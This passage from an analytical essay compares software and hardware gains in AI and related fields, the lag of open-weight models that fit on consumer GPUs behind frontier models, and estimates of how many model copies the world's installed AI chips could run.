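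The model is also an extreme case. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) found that algorithms for linear programming improved only about ninefold on average over two decades, while computers became about 20 times faster. Algorithms for harder problems, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, improved about 50-fold. The gains behind these averages vary enormously. The averages also understate the software gain, because new programs solve in seconds many problems that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time.

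### Chess on a 1994 desktop

Chess is closer to AI. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs that did not use a neural network, and limited how many positions it could examine until it played only as well as Kasparov. Hippke used old benchmarks to match each limit to a processor.

Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second, and an Intel 486 desktop processor from 1994 could perform 70 million. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov three years later, had 480 special-purpose chess chips. In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke puts Stockfish at about 3,000 on a Pentium II from 1997. That is 150 points above Kasparov's rating, a lead that means an expected 70 per cent of the points in a match. Hippke estimates that better algorithms had the same effect as 100 to 1,000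 times more computing, or about ten years of hardware progress.

The program did not run on a 486, and Hippke kept its memory constant, although old machines had much less. Stockfish's advantage over older programs also shrank at the speeds of still earlier processors, because no algorithm can do much with so few operations. Leela Chess Zero, which does use a neural network, performed worse on slow hardware. It needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000, and some old machines might not be able to run its network at all. Since most current AI consists of neural networks, Leela is probably the better guide to it.

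Paul Christiano asked for the reverse experiment, with an old program on a modern machine. Hippke first tried Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish, so he could not measure how much weaker it was. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) therefore compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, a good desktop processor became about eight times as fast. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three, although Hippke tested only very fast games, of 30 seconds or less.

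Christiano also wanted to know how much of the progress in chess programs came from adapting them to bigger computers. Programmers who tune a program for modern machines may improve it much more on those machines than on a 486. Hippke's second experiment covers too short a period to measure this effect, but Stockfish's shrinking advantage on the slowest processors suggests that it exists.

### Digit readers and GPT-2

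In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022, and his *Deep Neural Nets* describes a network of about 1,000 neurons and a dataset of 7,291 small images. According to a summary in Siji Weekly's *深度神经网络*, training ran about 3,000 times faster than in 1989, and adding modern methods cut errors by 60 per cent.

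Faster hardware shortened training time but did not make the same network more accurate. Better methods improved its accuracy using the same few thousand images. The gains in speed and accuracy have different units, so we can't say which was larger. Some of the modern methods, such as training on slightly altered copies of each image, tend to need more computing, so LeCun's team might not have been able to use them all.

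For larger networks, Hernandez and Brown (2020) reported in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years. They thought this figure might greatly understate progress because it leaves out the work that made such a classifier possible.

A more recent example concerns GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures for the original training run and for a new one that scored slightly higher on a set of 22 tests:

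2019: 32 TPUs × 168 hours × $8 = $43,000

January 2026: 8 H100s × 3.04 hours × $3 = $73

The cost fell about 590-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. The number of chip-hours fell 221-fold, and the price per hour fell 2.7-fold. If this type of TPU was two to four times as fast as Nvidia's V100, an H100 is two to four times as fast as the TPU. Cheaper and faster hardware therefore contributed a factor of 5 to 11, and software contributed a factor of 55 to 110. Software here includes better training data and better use of each chip's peak speed.

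A comparison on identical hardware confirms that software can improve quickly. Willison (2025) reported in October that Karpathy's code needed about 12 hours on eight H100s to beat GPT-2. By the end of January, it needed a quarter of that time. Hardware became more expensive later that year, and at the advertised H100 price of $3.92 an hour, the January run would cost $95. These figures exclude the failed experiments of Karpathy and the many others whose methods he used.

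| Task | Period | Hardware gain | Software gain | Software gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear programming model | 1988–2003 | 1,000-fold (probably assumed) | 43,500-fold | 104% |
| Linear programming, average | 2001–2020 | 20-fold | 9-fold | 12% |
| Whole-number problems, average | 2001–2020 | 20-fold | 50-fold | 23% |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2021 | 8-fold | 32-fold | 54% |
| Training a model like GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | 5- to 11-fold | 55- to 110-fold | 77–96% |

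Software improved more than hardware in every row except average linear programming. People often chose to study these tasks because progress had been striking, so the table does not show what happens in a typical field.

### A language model on a 1990s PC

EXO Labs, which develops software for running AI on everyday devices, ran language models on a Windows 98 computer. Hackaday's *Modern AI On Vintage Hardware* (2025) describes the machine, which had a Pentium II processor and 128 megabytes of memory. A 260,000-parameter model produced 39 tokens a second, and a 15-million-parameter model produced about one.

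These models can write simple stories, but they are thousands of times smaller than the ones most people use. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* also gives a speed of 0.0093 tokens a second, estimated from benchmarks, for Llama 3.2 1B, a small modern model with about a billion parameters. At that speed, a 100-token answer would take about three hours. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up about 500 megabytes, four times the computer's memory, so the computer would have to keep reading parts of it from disk.

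A faster old machine does somewhat better. SupraLabs, which makes small language models, reports that a user ran its 50-million-parameter model on a 1-gigahertz Athlon, a processor from about 1999, at 1.3 tokens a second. The user found the model "somewhat silly and inconsistent". Hackaday argues that tiny models can still be useful if their job is narrow enough. That is plausible, but much weaker than the claim that a 1990s PC could have run a general assistant.

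Training would have been harder still. At one token a second, the Pentium II performs about 3 × 10⁷ useful operations per second on the 15-million-parameter model. Training that model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, takes:

6 × (15 × 10⁶) × (300 × 10⁶) = 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

Training the model would take about 28 years on the Pentium II and about a minute on an H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak. The experiment shows that an old computer can run a very small model that was trained on a new computer.

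### When better methods need bigger computers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against expecting much from old hardware. Regressions on published models suggest that language-model algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and changed one component at a time, a procedure called ablation. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together cut it by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

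Those changes included the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network for text, to the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Gundlach and colleagues then trained both types at many sizes. Loss, the error a model makes when predicting text, fell with training compute C in a regular way:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this equation is a straight line, and α is how steeply it falls. A method that lowers A but leaves α unchanged produces a parallel line and reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. A method that raises α makes the lines spread apart, so the savings grow as a developer uses more compute.

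The fitted α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. Setting their losses equal gives the factor by which an LSTM needs more compute than a Transformer trained with C:

LSTM compute / Transformer compute = constant × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = constant × C^0.388

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss fell. Extending the lines to the scale of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives an advantage of about 77-fold. Undoing four later refinements to the Transformer changed the slope only from 0.093 to 0.089, so those refinements help small and large models about equally.

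A second gain that depends on scale came from a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. A 2020 rule favoured larger models, while the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increased both at the same rate. The older rule works about as well at moderate scales but wastes more and more compute as training runs grow.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the Transformer, 3.7-fold to the new rule and 2.6-fold to everything else. Together these give a gain of about 3,360-fold over 11 years, or 2.1-fold each year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, or 31 per cent a year, which is less than the 41 per cent a year by which Nvidia's GPUs improved per dollar.

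The Pentium II would take about ten years to perform 10¹⁶ operations, so nearly any model trained on it would fall below the scale at which the Transformer is most useful. An RTX 4090 in a new gaming computer would perform about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations in a month at 40 per cent of its peak. By the formula, its owner would get about a seventh of the advantage that a large developer got from the Transformer in 2023, but that would still be a large improvement over an LSTM.

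Slopes also matter much less for someone who only wants to run a model, because a large developer can train it and the user can then download it. Scale-dependent gains therefore limit what small computers can train much more than what they can run.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that reaching frontier scale means extending the lines by about five orders of magnitude, and the slopes might change over that range. Small errors in the slopes matter too. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the slopes by 25 per cent in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. They also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap, since researchers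 have spent years learning to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an earlier statistical study, Anson Ho and colleagues tested for changing slopes and judged the effect negligible. This is weak evidence compared with a controlled experiment, because regressions cannot easily separate the effects of better methods from those of more compute.

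Some evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues even understate the importance of scale. They treat mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each token, as a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites estimates of sevenfold and 20-fold gains at large scales. It also mentions a method that becomes less useful with scale. Filtering out poor training data helps small models, but one paper found that with enough compute it is better not to filter at all.

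Better data may help small computers more than any other improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) combined seven model designs with seven public datasets, one design and one dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, which an RTX 4090 could perform in a few days, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and newer model designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

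The newest data and design together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. This is much less than 12 × 3.7, or 44, so the savings overlapped, as they did in the ablations. The annual gain is also about half the threefold gain that Anson Ho and colleagues estimated. Patel and Han attribute part of the difference to methods that help only in larger models. They also note that many improvements in model design made it possible to train large models at all, and a test on small models does not measure that benefit.

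The GPT-2 runs are consistent with this. If the 2026 run's chips averaged 40 per cent of their peak, it used roughly 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and software had improved 1.8- to 2-fold a year. At the scale of a good home computer, 1.5- to 2-fold a year is a better guess for software improvement than threefold, and even that range is probably too high for a 1990s PC.

### The computing needed to find a method

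A method that improves faster with added compute can look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even worse than a well-tuned older method. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute make such methods harder to discover as well as less useful. The 2020 rule for dividing compute shows how small experiments can mislead. It was meant to guide large training runs but recommended the wrong balance, an error later researchers traced partly to the small size of the models it was based on.

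Forethought adds that larger computers reduce the skill needed to recognise a good idea. If nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, which would still be impossible to miss. In a small experiment, the same mistakes could hide the whole advantage.

The Transformer did not strictly need a large computer. Its advantage was already about eightfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which the fastest supercomputer of 1997 could perform in about a quarter of an hour and a Pentium II in about a year. Researchers then lacked the idea, as McCarthy would have said, but they would also have needed many attempts to find it. Even though Gundlach and colleagues knew exactly what to compare, their final experiments took three days on eight V100s.

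People with small computers can benefit from such a search without repeating it. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the output of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 per cent of the compute used to train BERT. As with Alpaca, that figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

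## What AI models already run on consumer hardware

Anyone with a good gaming computer can download Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a language model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in February 2026, and run it offline. On benchmarks it does about as well as the world's best model did 11 months earlier. Because the software already exists, it is more direct evidence of what existing hardware can do than estimates of the brain's computing power or trials on old PCs. It is harder to determine how much of what people want from AI such a model can do.

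### Three sizes of computer

A model runs at full speed only if it fits in the GPU's own memory. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI added up what has to fit:

memory = parameters + record of the conversation + overhead

Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming GPU of 2025, has 32 GB of memory, enough for a model with roughly 40 billion parameters. The older RTX 4090, with 24 GB, can hold about 27 billion. These estimates assume that each parameter takes up 0.54 bytes, which is typical of models stored at 4 bits per parameter. They also allow about 7 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for overhead.

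The table applies the same 0.54 bytes to three open-weight models from 2026.

| Hardware | Model | Parameters | Memory for parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming GPU (RTX 5090, 32 GB) | Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 19 GB |
| One server with eight H100s (640 GB) | Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B | 397 billion | 214 GB |
| Data centre (at least three such servers) | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,500 GB |

Anyone may download an open-weight model, but some are too large to run at home. The weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would alone fill the memory of 19 H100 data-center GPUs. Eight H100s cost about $208,000 at late-2025 prices, while the RTX 5090, a consumer card, cost under $2,500 in August 2025.

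Companies seldom publish the sizes of their closed models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated them from how many questions about obscure facts each model answers correctly. Several closed models may be larger than the largest open-weight model in the sample, which had 1.6 trillion parameters, but the estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

A much larger model can be only slightly better on benchmarks. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI scores the smaller Qwen model at 144.9 and the larger one at 146.1, with confidence intervals that overlap almost completely. The server is still worth having for a business because it can serve many users at once.

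### How far home computers are behind

Somala and Emberson compared the best models that fit on a gaming GPU with the best models overall. They fitted a straight line to each group's top scores over time and measured the average distance between the lines in months. The models that fit on a gaming GPU were 6 to 12 months behind, depending on the test. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, answered 74 per cent of the science questions in GPQA-Diamond correctly. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent seven months earlier.

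The longest lag, 12.4 months, was on LMArena, a website where people ask a question, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Home models were also catching up there, gaining 125 rating points a year against 80 for frontier models. Developers can tune a small model for a fixed set of exam questions more easily than for the unpredictable questions users ask, so LMArena may be the better guide to ordinary use. Somala and Emberson warn that the real lag may be somewhat longer than benchmarks suggest.

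As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, included no update of this study, but the capability index allows a rough one. According to Epoch AI, the frontier reached 144.6 on the index at the end of March 2025 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B reached 144.9 in late February 2026, about 11 months later. Given the uncertainty in its score, the lag could be anywhere from 7 to 17 months. Epoch tested the version that Alibaba hosts, and a 4-bit copy run at home might score slightly lower.

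Open-weight models that need a server or a data centre are closer to the frontier. For each day from January to late May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in their previous study. It rises to six months if the open-weight model must have a higher estimated score than the closed model. The 11-month lag for a gaming GPU uses this stricter standard, so limited memory seems to put the home user about five months further behind.

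A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability, because the best models improve quickly. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model by then scored 60.

The lag also depends on the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than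 a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even at release. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open-weight models from 2025.

| Open-weight models | Test | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit on one gaming GPU, to August 2025 | Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 | Epoch AI |
| Fit on one gaming GPU, to August 2025 | MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 7.3 | Epoch AI |
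| Fit on one gaming GPU, to August 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 | Epoch AI |
| Fit on one gaming GPU, to August 2025 | LMArena | 12.4 | Epoch AI |
| Any size, January–May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4–6 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Simulated network attack | 7 | AISI |
| Any size, September 2026 | Furniture assembly, from photographs | 7 | Epoch AI |
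| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch's index of hacking ability | 6–7 | Epoch AI |

None of the 2026 results in this table is for a model known to fit on a gaming GPU, so "four months behind" should not be read as describing what people can run at home.

### How small models got better

The simplest technique is quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into small blocks and stores a scale factor with each block to fit those values to the block's range. The scale factors bring the average size of a 4-bit parameter to slightly more than half a byte. At 16 bits per parameter, an RTX 5090 could hold a model of only about 11 billion parameters.

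Distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used text from its large model R1 to retrain Qwen2.5 32B, which fits on a gaming GPU. In Epoch's data, the model's score after retraining rose from 47 to 62 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, but only from 70 to 74 per cent on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge across many subjects as well as reasoning.

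Part of that gain came from longer reasoning, because the small model had also learned to write out intermediate steps before answering. A home user can therefore make up for a smaller model by waiting longer. Reasoning models sometimes write 20,000 tokens for one answer, which takes about five minutes at the 67 tokens a second calculated earlier for a 30-billion-parameter model. On Epoch's assumptions, the record of the conversation then grows to about 16 GB, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters on an RTX 5090. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B would no longer fit unless its record were smaller than Epoch assumes, although the record can be compressed.

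The "A3B" in that model's name means that about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters are active for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small part of the network selects which sections, or experts, to use next. This design generates text faster but doesn't save memory. Somala and Emberson note that such models perform worse than ordinary ones with the same total number of parameters.

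Developers have also trained small models on more data. According to Epoch AI, training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models have used about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, because that rule minimises the compute needed to train a model, not to run it.

### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure the combined effect of such improvements. They defined a model's capability density as:

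density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Xiao and colleagues trained reference models of six sizes and fitted a curve that predicts a model's error from its size. They used existing open-weight models to relate error to benchmark scores. Together, these two relationships let them convert a benchmark score into an effective parameter count. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

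Across 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks, the highest density achieved so far rose exponentially:

ln(highest density) = 0.007 × days + constant

Density therefore doubled every ln 2 / 0.007 = 99 days, or 3.3 months. The version published in November 2025 covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months (Tsinghua University, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*). At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls almost 11-fold a year.

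If the densing law is even roughly right, better models have done far more for home users than better hardware. The largest model that fits on a top gaming GPU grew from 27 billion parameters on the RTX 4090, released in late 2022, to 40 billion on the RTX 5090, released in early 2025. That is a 1.5-fold gain in 27 months, while the law implies that model density rose about 200-fold. Even if density had doubled only half as fast, it would have risen about 14-fold.

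The exact rate is uncertain. The largest reference model had only 0.8 billion parameters, so the effective size of any larger model is an extrapolation. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on which benchmarks and reference models are used. Some of them worked at ModelBest, a company involved in the MiniCPM series of small models, and they use a MiniCPM model as an example of rapid progress. Test questions leaking into training data would also make density appear to rise.

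Xiao and colleagues also found that distillation and pruning (removing parts of a finished model) usually produce a model with lower density than the original. This is compatible with DeepSeek's success, because a distilled model can be better than other models of its size and still have less capability per parameter than the model it came from.

The densing law suggests that in 21 months a model with 40 billion parameters could match one as large as Kimi K3. Ahmad Osman of Osmantic similarly forecasts in *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) that a single RTX 5090 should be able to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. In AISI's tests, closed models had reached GLM-5.2's level on short hacking tasks by February 2026. If Osman is right, home computers would reach that level almost two years later, a longer lag than Epoch measured in 2025.

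### Facts that do not compress

Li mainly objects that the densing law holds for reasoning but not for knowledge. Better methods can make reasoning more compact, but a model has to store any fact it can't work out from others, such as the founding year of an obscure museum. Earlier research puts the limit at about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

To test this, Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, about facts such as the founding years of institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Among 100 open-weight models with known release dates, scores for models of the same size rose by only 0.13 percentage points per month of release date, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law predicts a rise of 1.29 points a month. That prediction implies that a model with ten times as many parameters answers about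 15 per cent more of the questions correctly.

Scores on other tests, again at a fixed model size, show the same contrast. They rose by 2 points a month on GPQA-Diamond, which depends heavily on reasoning, by 0.6 on MMLU, and by only 0.03 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

Li's questions may exaggerate how closely knowledge follows size, because Li removed any question that a less capable reference model got right and a more capable one got wrong. The SimpleQA comparison doesn't have this problem, but it covers only ten models. Li's claim that the results falsify the densing law is too strong, because the law describes the best models' scores on five benchmarks, none of which consists of obscure facts. The results do show that the law doesn't apply to every kind of capability.

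They also make the small Qwen model look worse than the capability index does. Li found that knowledge in mixture-of-experts models follows the total number of parameters more closely than the number active for each token. The larger Qwen model has 11 times as many total parameters, so it should answer about 16 per cent more of Li's questions, even though the two models score almost the same on the index.

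### What a small model can and cannot do

Small models do well on questions that need reasoning but little specialised knowledge, and on everyday requests. In August 2025 the best home model in Epoch's data had an LMArena rating of 1,382, and OpenAI's newly released GPT-5 had 1,461. The rating system turns that difference into an expected share of votes:

1 / (1 + 10^((1,461 − 1,382)/400)) = 39%

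People would therefore have preferred the home model's answer about four times in ten. This is probably the best evidence that a gaming GPU is enough for much of what people ask. But voters can't always tell which answer is correct, and comparisons of single answers are weak evidence of how well a model would handle long projects.

Small models are weak on obscure facts and sometimes give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Li found wrong-answer rates of 37 to 47 per cent on questions about founding years, compared with less than 1 per cent for capital cities. Letting the model search the web or a stored encyclopaedia partly fixes this, because the model itself then needs to store much less. The user still has to notice when a search is needed, or have software that searches every time.

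Weakness at long autonomous work is harder to fix. AISI found that even large open-weight models were further behind on the 32-step network attack than on short tasks. However, it had fewer long tests and could not tell whether the models lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep to a plan. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each run. A home GPU would take 17 days to write that many at 67 tokens a second, although much of the text an agent processes is read, which is faster than writing.

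Edwards and Emberson also cite evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen, plausibly because developers tune open-weight models more heavily for public tests. Relying on a single benchmark can also be misleading. Hunyuan-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, scored 61 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, almost the same as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which is five times as large. On MMLU-Pro, however, it scored 52 per cent and the larger model 74. The difference could come from tuning or from the knowledge that MMLU-Pro requires, but either way, someone who chose Hunyuan-4B for its GPQA score would be disappointed.

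### What "most" and "needed" mean

Whether existing hardware supports most of the capabilities people need depends on whether requests are counted equally or weighted by value. The LMArena result suggests that a gaming GPU can already handle a large share of requests if they are counted equally. But one programming job might be worth more to someone than the 50 small requests they made in the same week.

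The answer is less favourable if we count only work that customers pay for. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. If they are right, open-weight models became useful for some of the most valuable work only in mid-2026. Kimi K3, at least, is far too large to run on a home computer.

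What people need from AI also changes with what is available. *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, a 2026 blog post named after one of Anthropic's most capable models, argues that more and more tasks reach a point where a smarter model hardly helps. A model that already summarises a letter well has little room to improve at it. This supports the claim for any fixed list of tasks. But people add tasks as models improve, and in 2023 few would have included a day of unsupervised programming.

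The fixed list doesn't work for purposes that depend on having a better model than someone else. A company defending its network needs to find weaknesses before attackers do, so last year's best model may be inadequate even if it is excellent in absolute terms. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. The same applies, to a lesser degree, to traders and to software firms competing for customers.

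No single group can decide what everyone needs, but benchmark designers choose which abilities to measure, and developers choose which models to make small. A person who wants a letter translated can reasonably consider their own computer enough, while a hospital or research laboratory can reasonably disagree. On evidence from 2025 and 2026, existing consumer hardware is plausibly enough to run models that handle common, short tasks, but not enough for the most demanding work. Nobody has shown that it meets most needs in a broader sense.

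### Dependence on large models

The main objection to treating small models as evidence that AI needs little hardware is that they rely on large ones. DeepSeek had to train R1 before it could use R1's output to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. Many methods also come from laboratories with large computers, and some of those methods produce larger gains at larger scale.

Li found signs that developers often train their models on the output of other companies' models. Independently trained models almost never give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. But when ERNIE 4.5, made by the Chinese company Baidu, and any of four models from other companies both got such a question wrong, their answers matched 36 to 50 per cent of the time. Li thinks a likely explanation is that ERNIE was trained heavily on a mixture of other models' output, although matching answers can't prove where the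 training data came from.

Distillation may also fail to transfer some abilities. In a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models at turning software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. CAISI had earlier found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models, though it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

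If large developers stopped training new models, small ones would probably improve more slowly. The objection is right about training and discovery, which still need far more hardware than anyone has at home. It is much weaker against the claim about running models, because a finished model works without the model used to train it. AISI makes the same point when it warns that once a developer has released a model's parameters, it can't withdraw them or stop people from removing the safeguards.

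A downloaded model becomes dated because it learns nothing after training. Its owner can connect it to a search engine for recent facts, but would have to wait for someone with a larger computer to release a more capable model.

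## The chips already installed and the hardware overhang argument

A gaming GPU can run a small model for one person, while the chips in the world's data centres could run a great many copies of a much larger one. If someone built a human-level system, the number of copies those chips could run would affect how suddenly it changed the world.

### How many chips there are

Nobody publishes a count of the world's AI chips, so Epoch estimates it from sales. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, describe a different method for each company. For Nvidia and AMD they start from revenue and divide by estimated prices. For Google they estimate what it pays Broadcom, which arranges the manufacture of its TPUs. Amazon is the hardest case. Two of its sites hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, which they take to be roughly half of the total. They then put all the chips on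 one scale:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed / H100's peak 8-bit speed)

A Trainium2 has about 66 per cent of an H100's speed, so 2.5 million of them count as about 1.7 million H100s.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two.

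Epoch's growth rates bring the estimate closer to the present. Sales up to mid-2025 came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, and Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), found that the total grew 2.6-fold over the next year:

12 million × 2.6 = 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026

A second calculation also gives a total of 31 million. Buyers added about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025, and Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), found that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 26 per cent a quarter. At that rate, buyers would have added 5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.3 million in the second. Both calculations rely on the same sales data, so their agreement shows only that Epoch's figures are consistent. If installation takes one quarter, these chips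 would all have been running by the end of September 2026.

Growth in total capacity has slowed to about threefold in 2025, from Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI finds some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

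Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The estimates don't subtract retired chips, which matters little because most of the stock is new. They also leave out gaming GPUs and the products of smaller chip makers.

### How many copies they could run

If each H100-equivalent achieves 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 31 million of them perform about 1.2 × 10²² useful operations per second. The table shows this figure divided by three estimates of the brain's processing power. In the last column, each copy counts as 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, on the assumption that it works all 168 hours.

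| Processing power per copy | H100-equivalents per copy | Copies | Full-time workers with the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 0.25 | 120 million | 500 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.5 | 12 million | 50 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 250 | 120,000 | 500,000 |

The world has about 3.6 billion workers. Existing chips could add the equivalent of 14 per cent to that workforce if each AI copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but only one worker for every 7,000 if each needs 10¹⁷. This thousandfold difference matters far more than Epoch's uncertainty about the number of chips or the choice between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, since switching to 8-bit would only double the number of copies.

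These figures assume the chips have enough memory. At 80 GB for each H100-equivalent, the whole stock holds about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes. If each copy needed its own 100 terabytes, Moravec's estimate of a brain's memory, only 25,000 copies would fit. But copies of one model can share its parameters, so each would need separate memory only for its current work and for what it had learned on its own.

The serving needs of present frontier models give another estimate. Suppose that such a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 13 tokens a second, or about ten words. That takes:

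2 × (100 × 10⁹) × 13 = 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s

This is a small fraction of even the lowest estimate of the brain's computation. At 10 per cent of peak, a more realistic rate for running a model, one H100 could do the arithmetic for 38 copies, and the world's chips could do it for 1.2 billion.

Memory limits reduce that number greatly. To compare chips, Epoch imagines an AI agent with 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. At 0.8 GB per thousand tokens, roughly what Epoch assumed for models on home computers, the record of that text takes up 210 GB. That fills the memory of 2.6 H100s, so the world's chips could hold about 12 million such agents. If developers compressed the record tenfold, the chips could hold 120 million.

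These totals happen to match the first two rows of the table, but they are for copies of today's models, which can't do everything a person can. They also show that counting operations alone can overstate the number of copies by a factor of 10 to 100.

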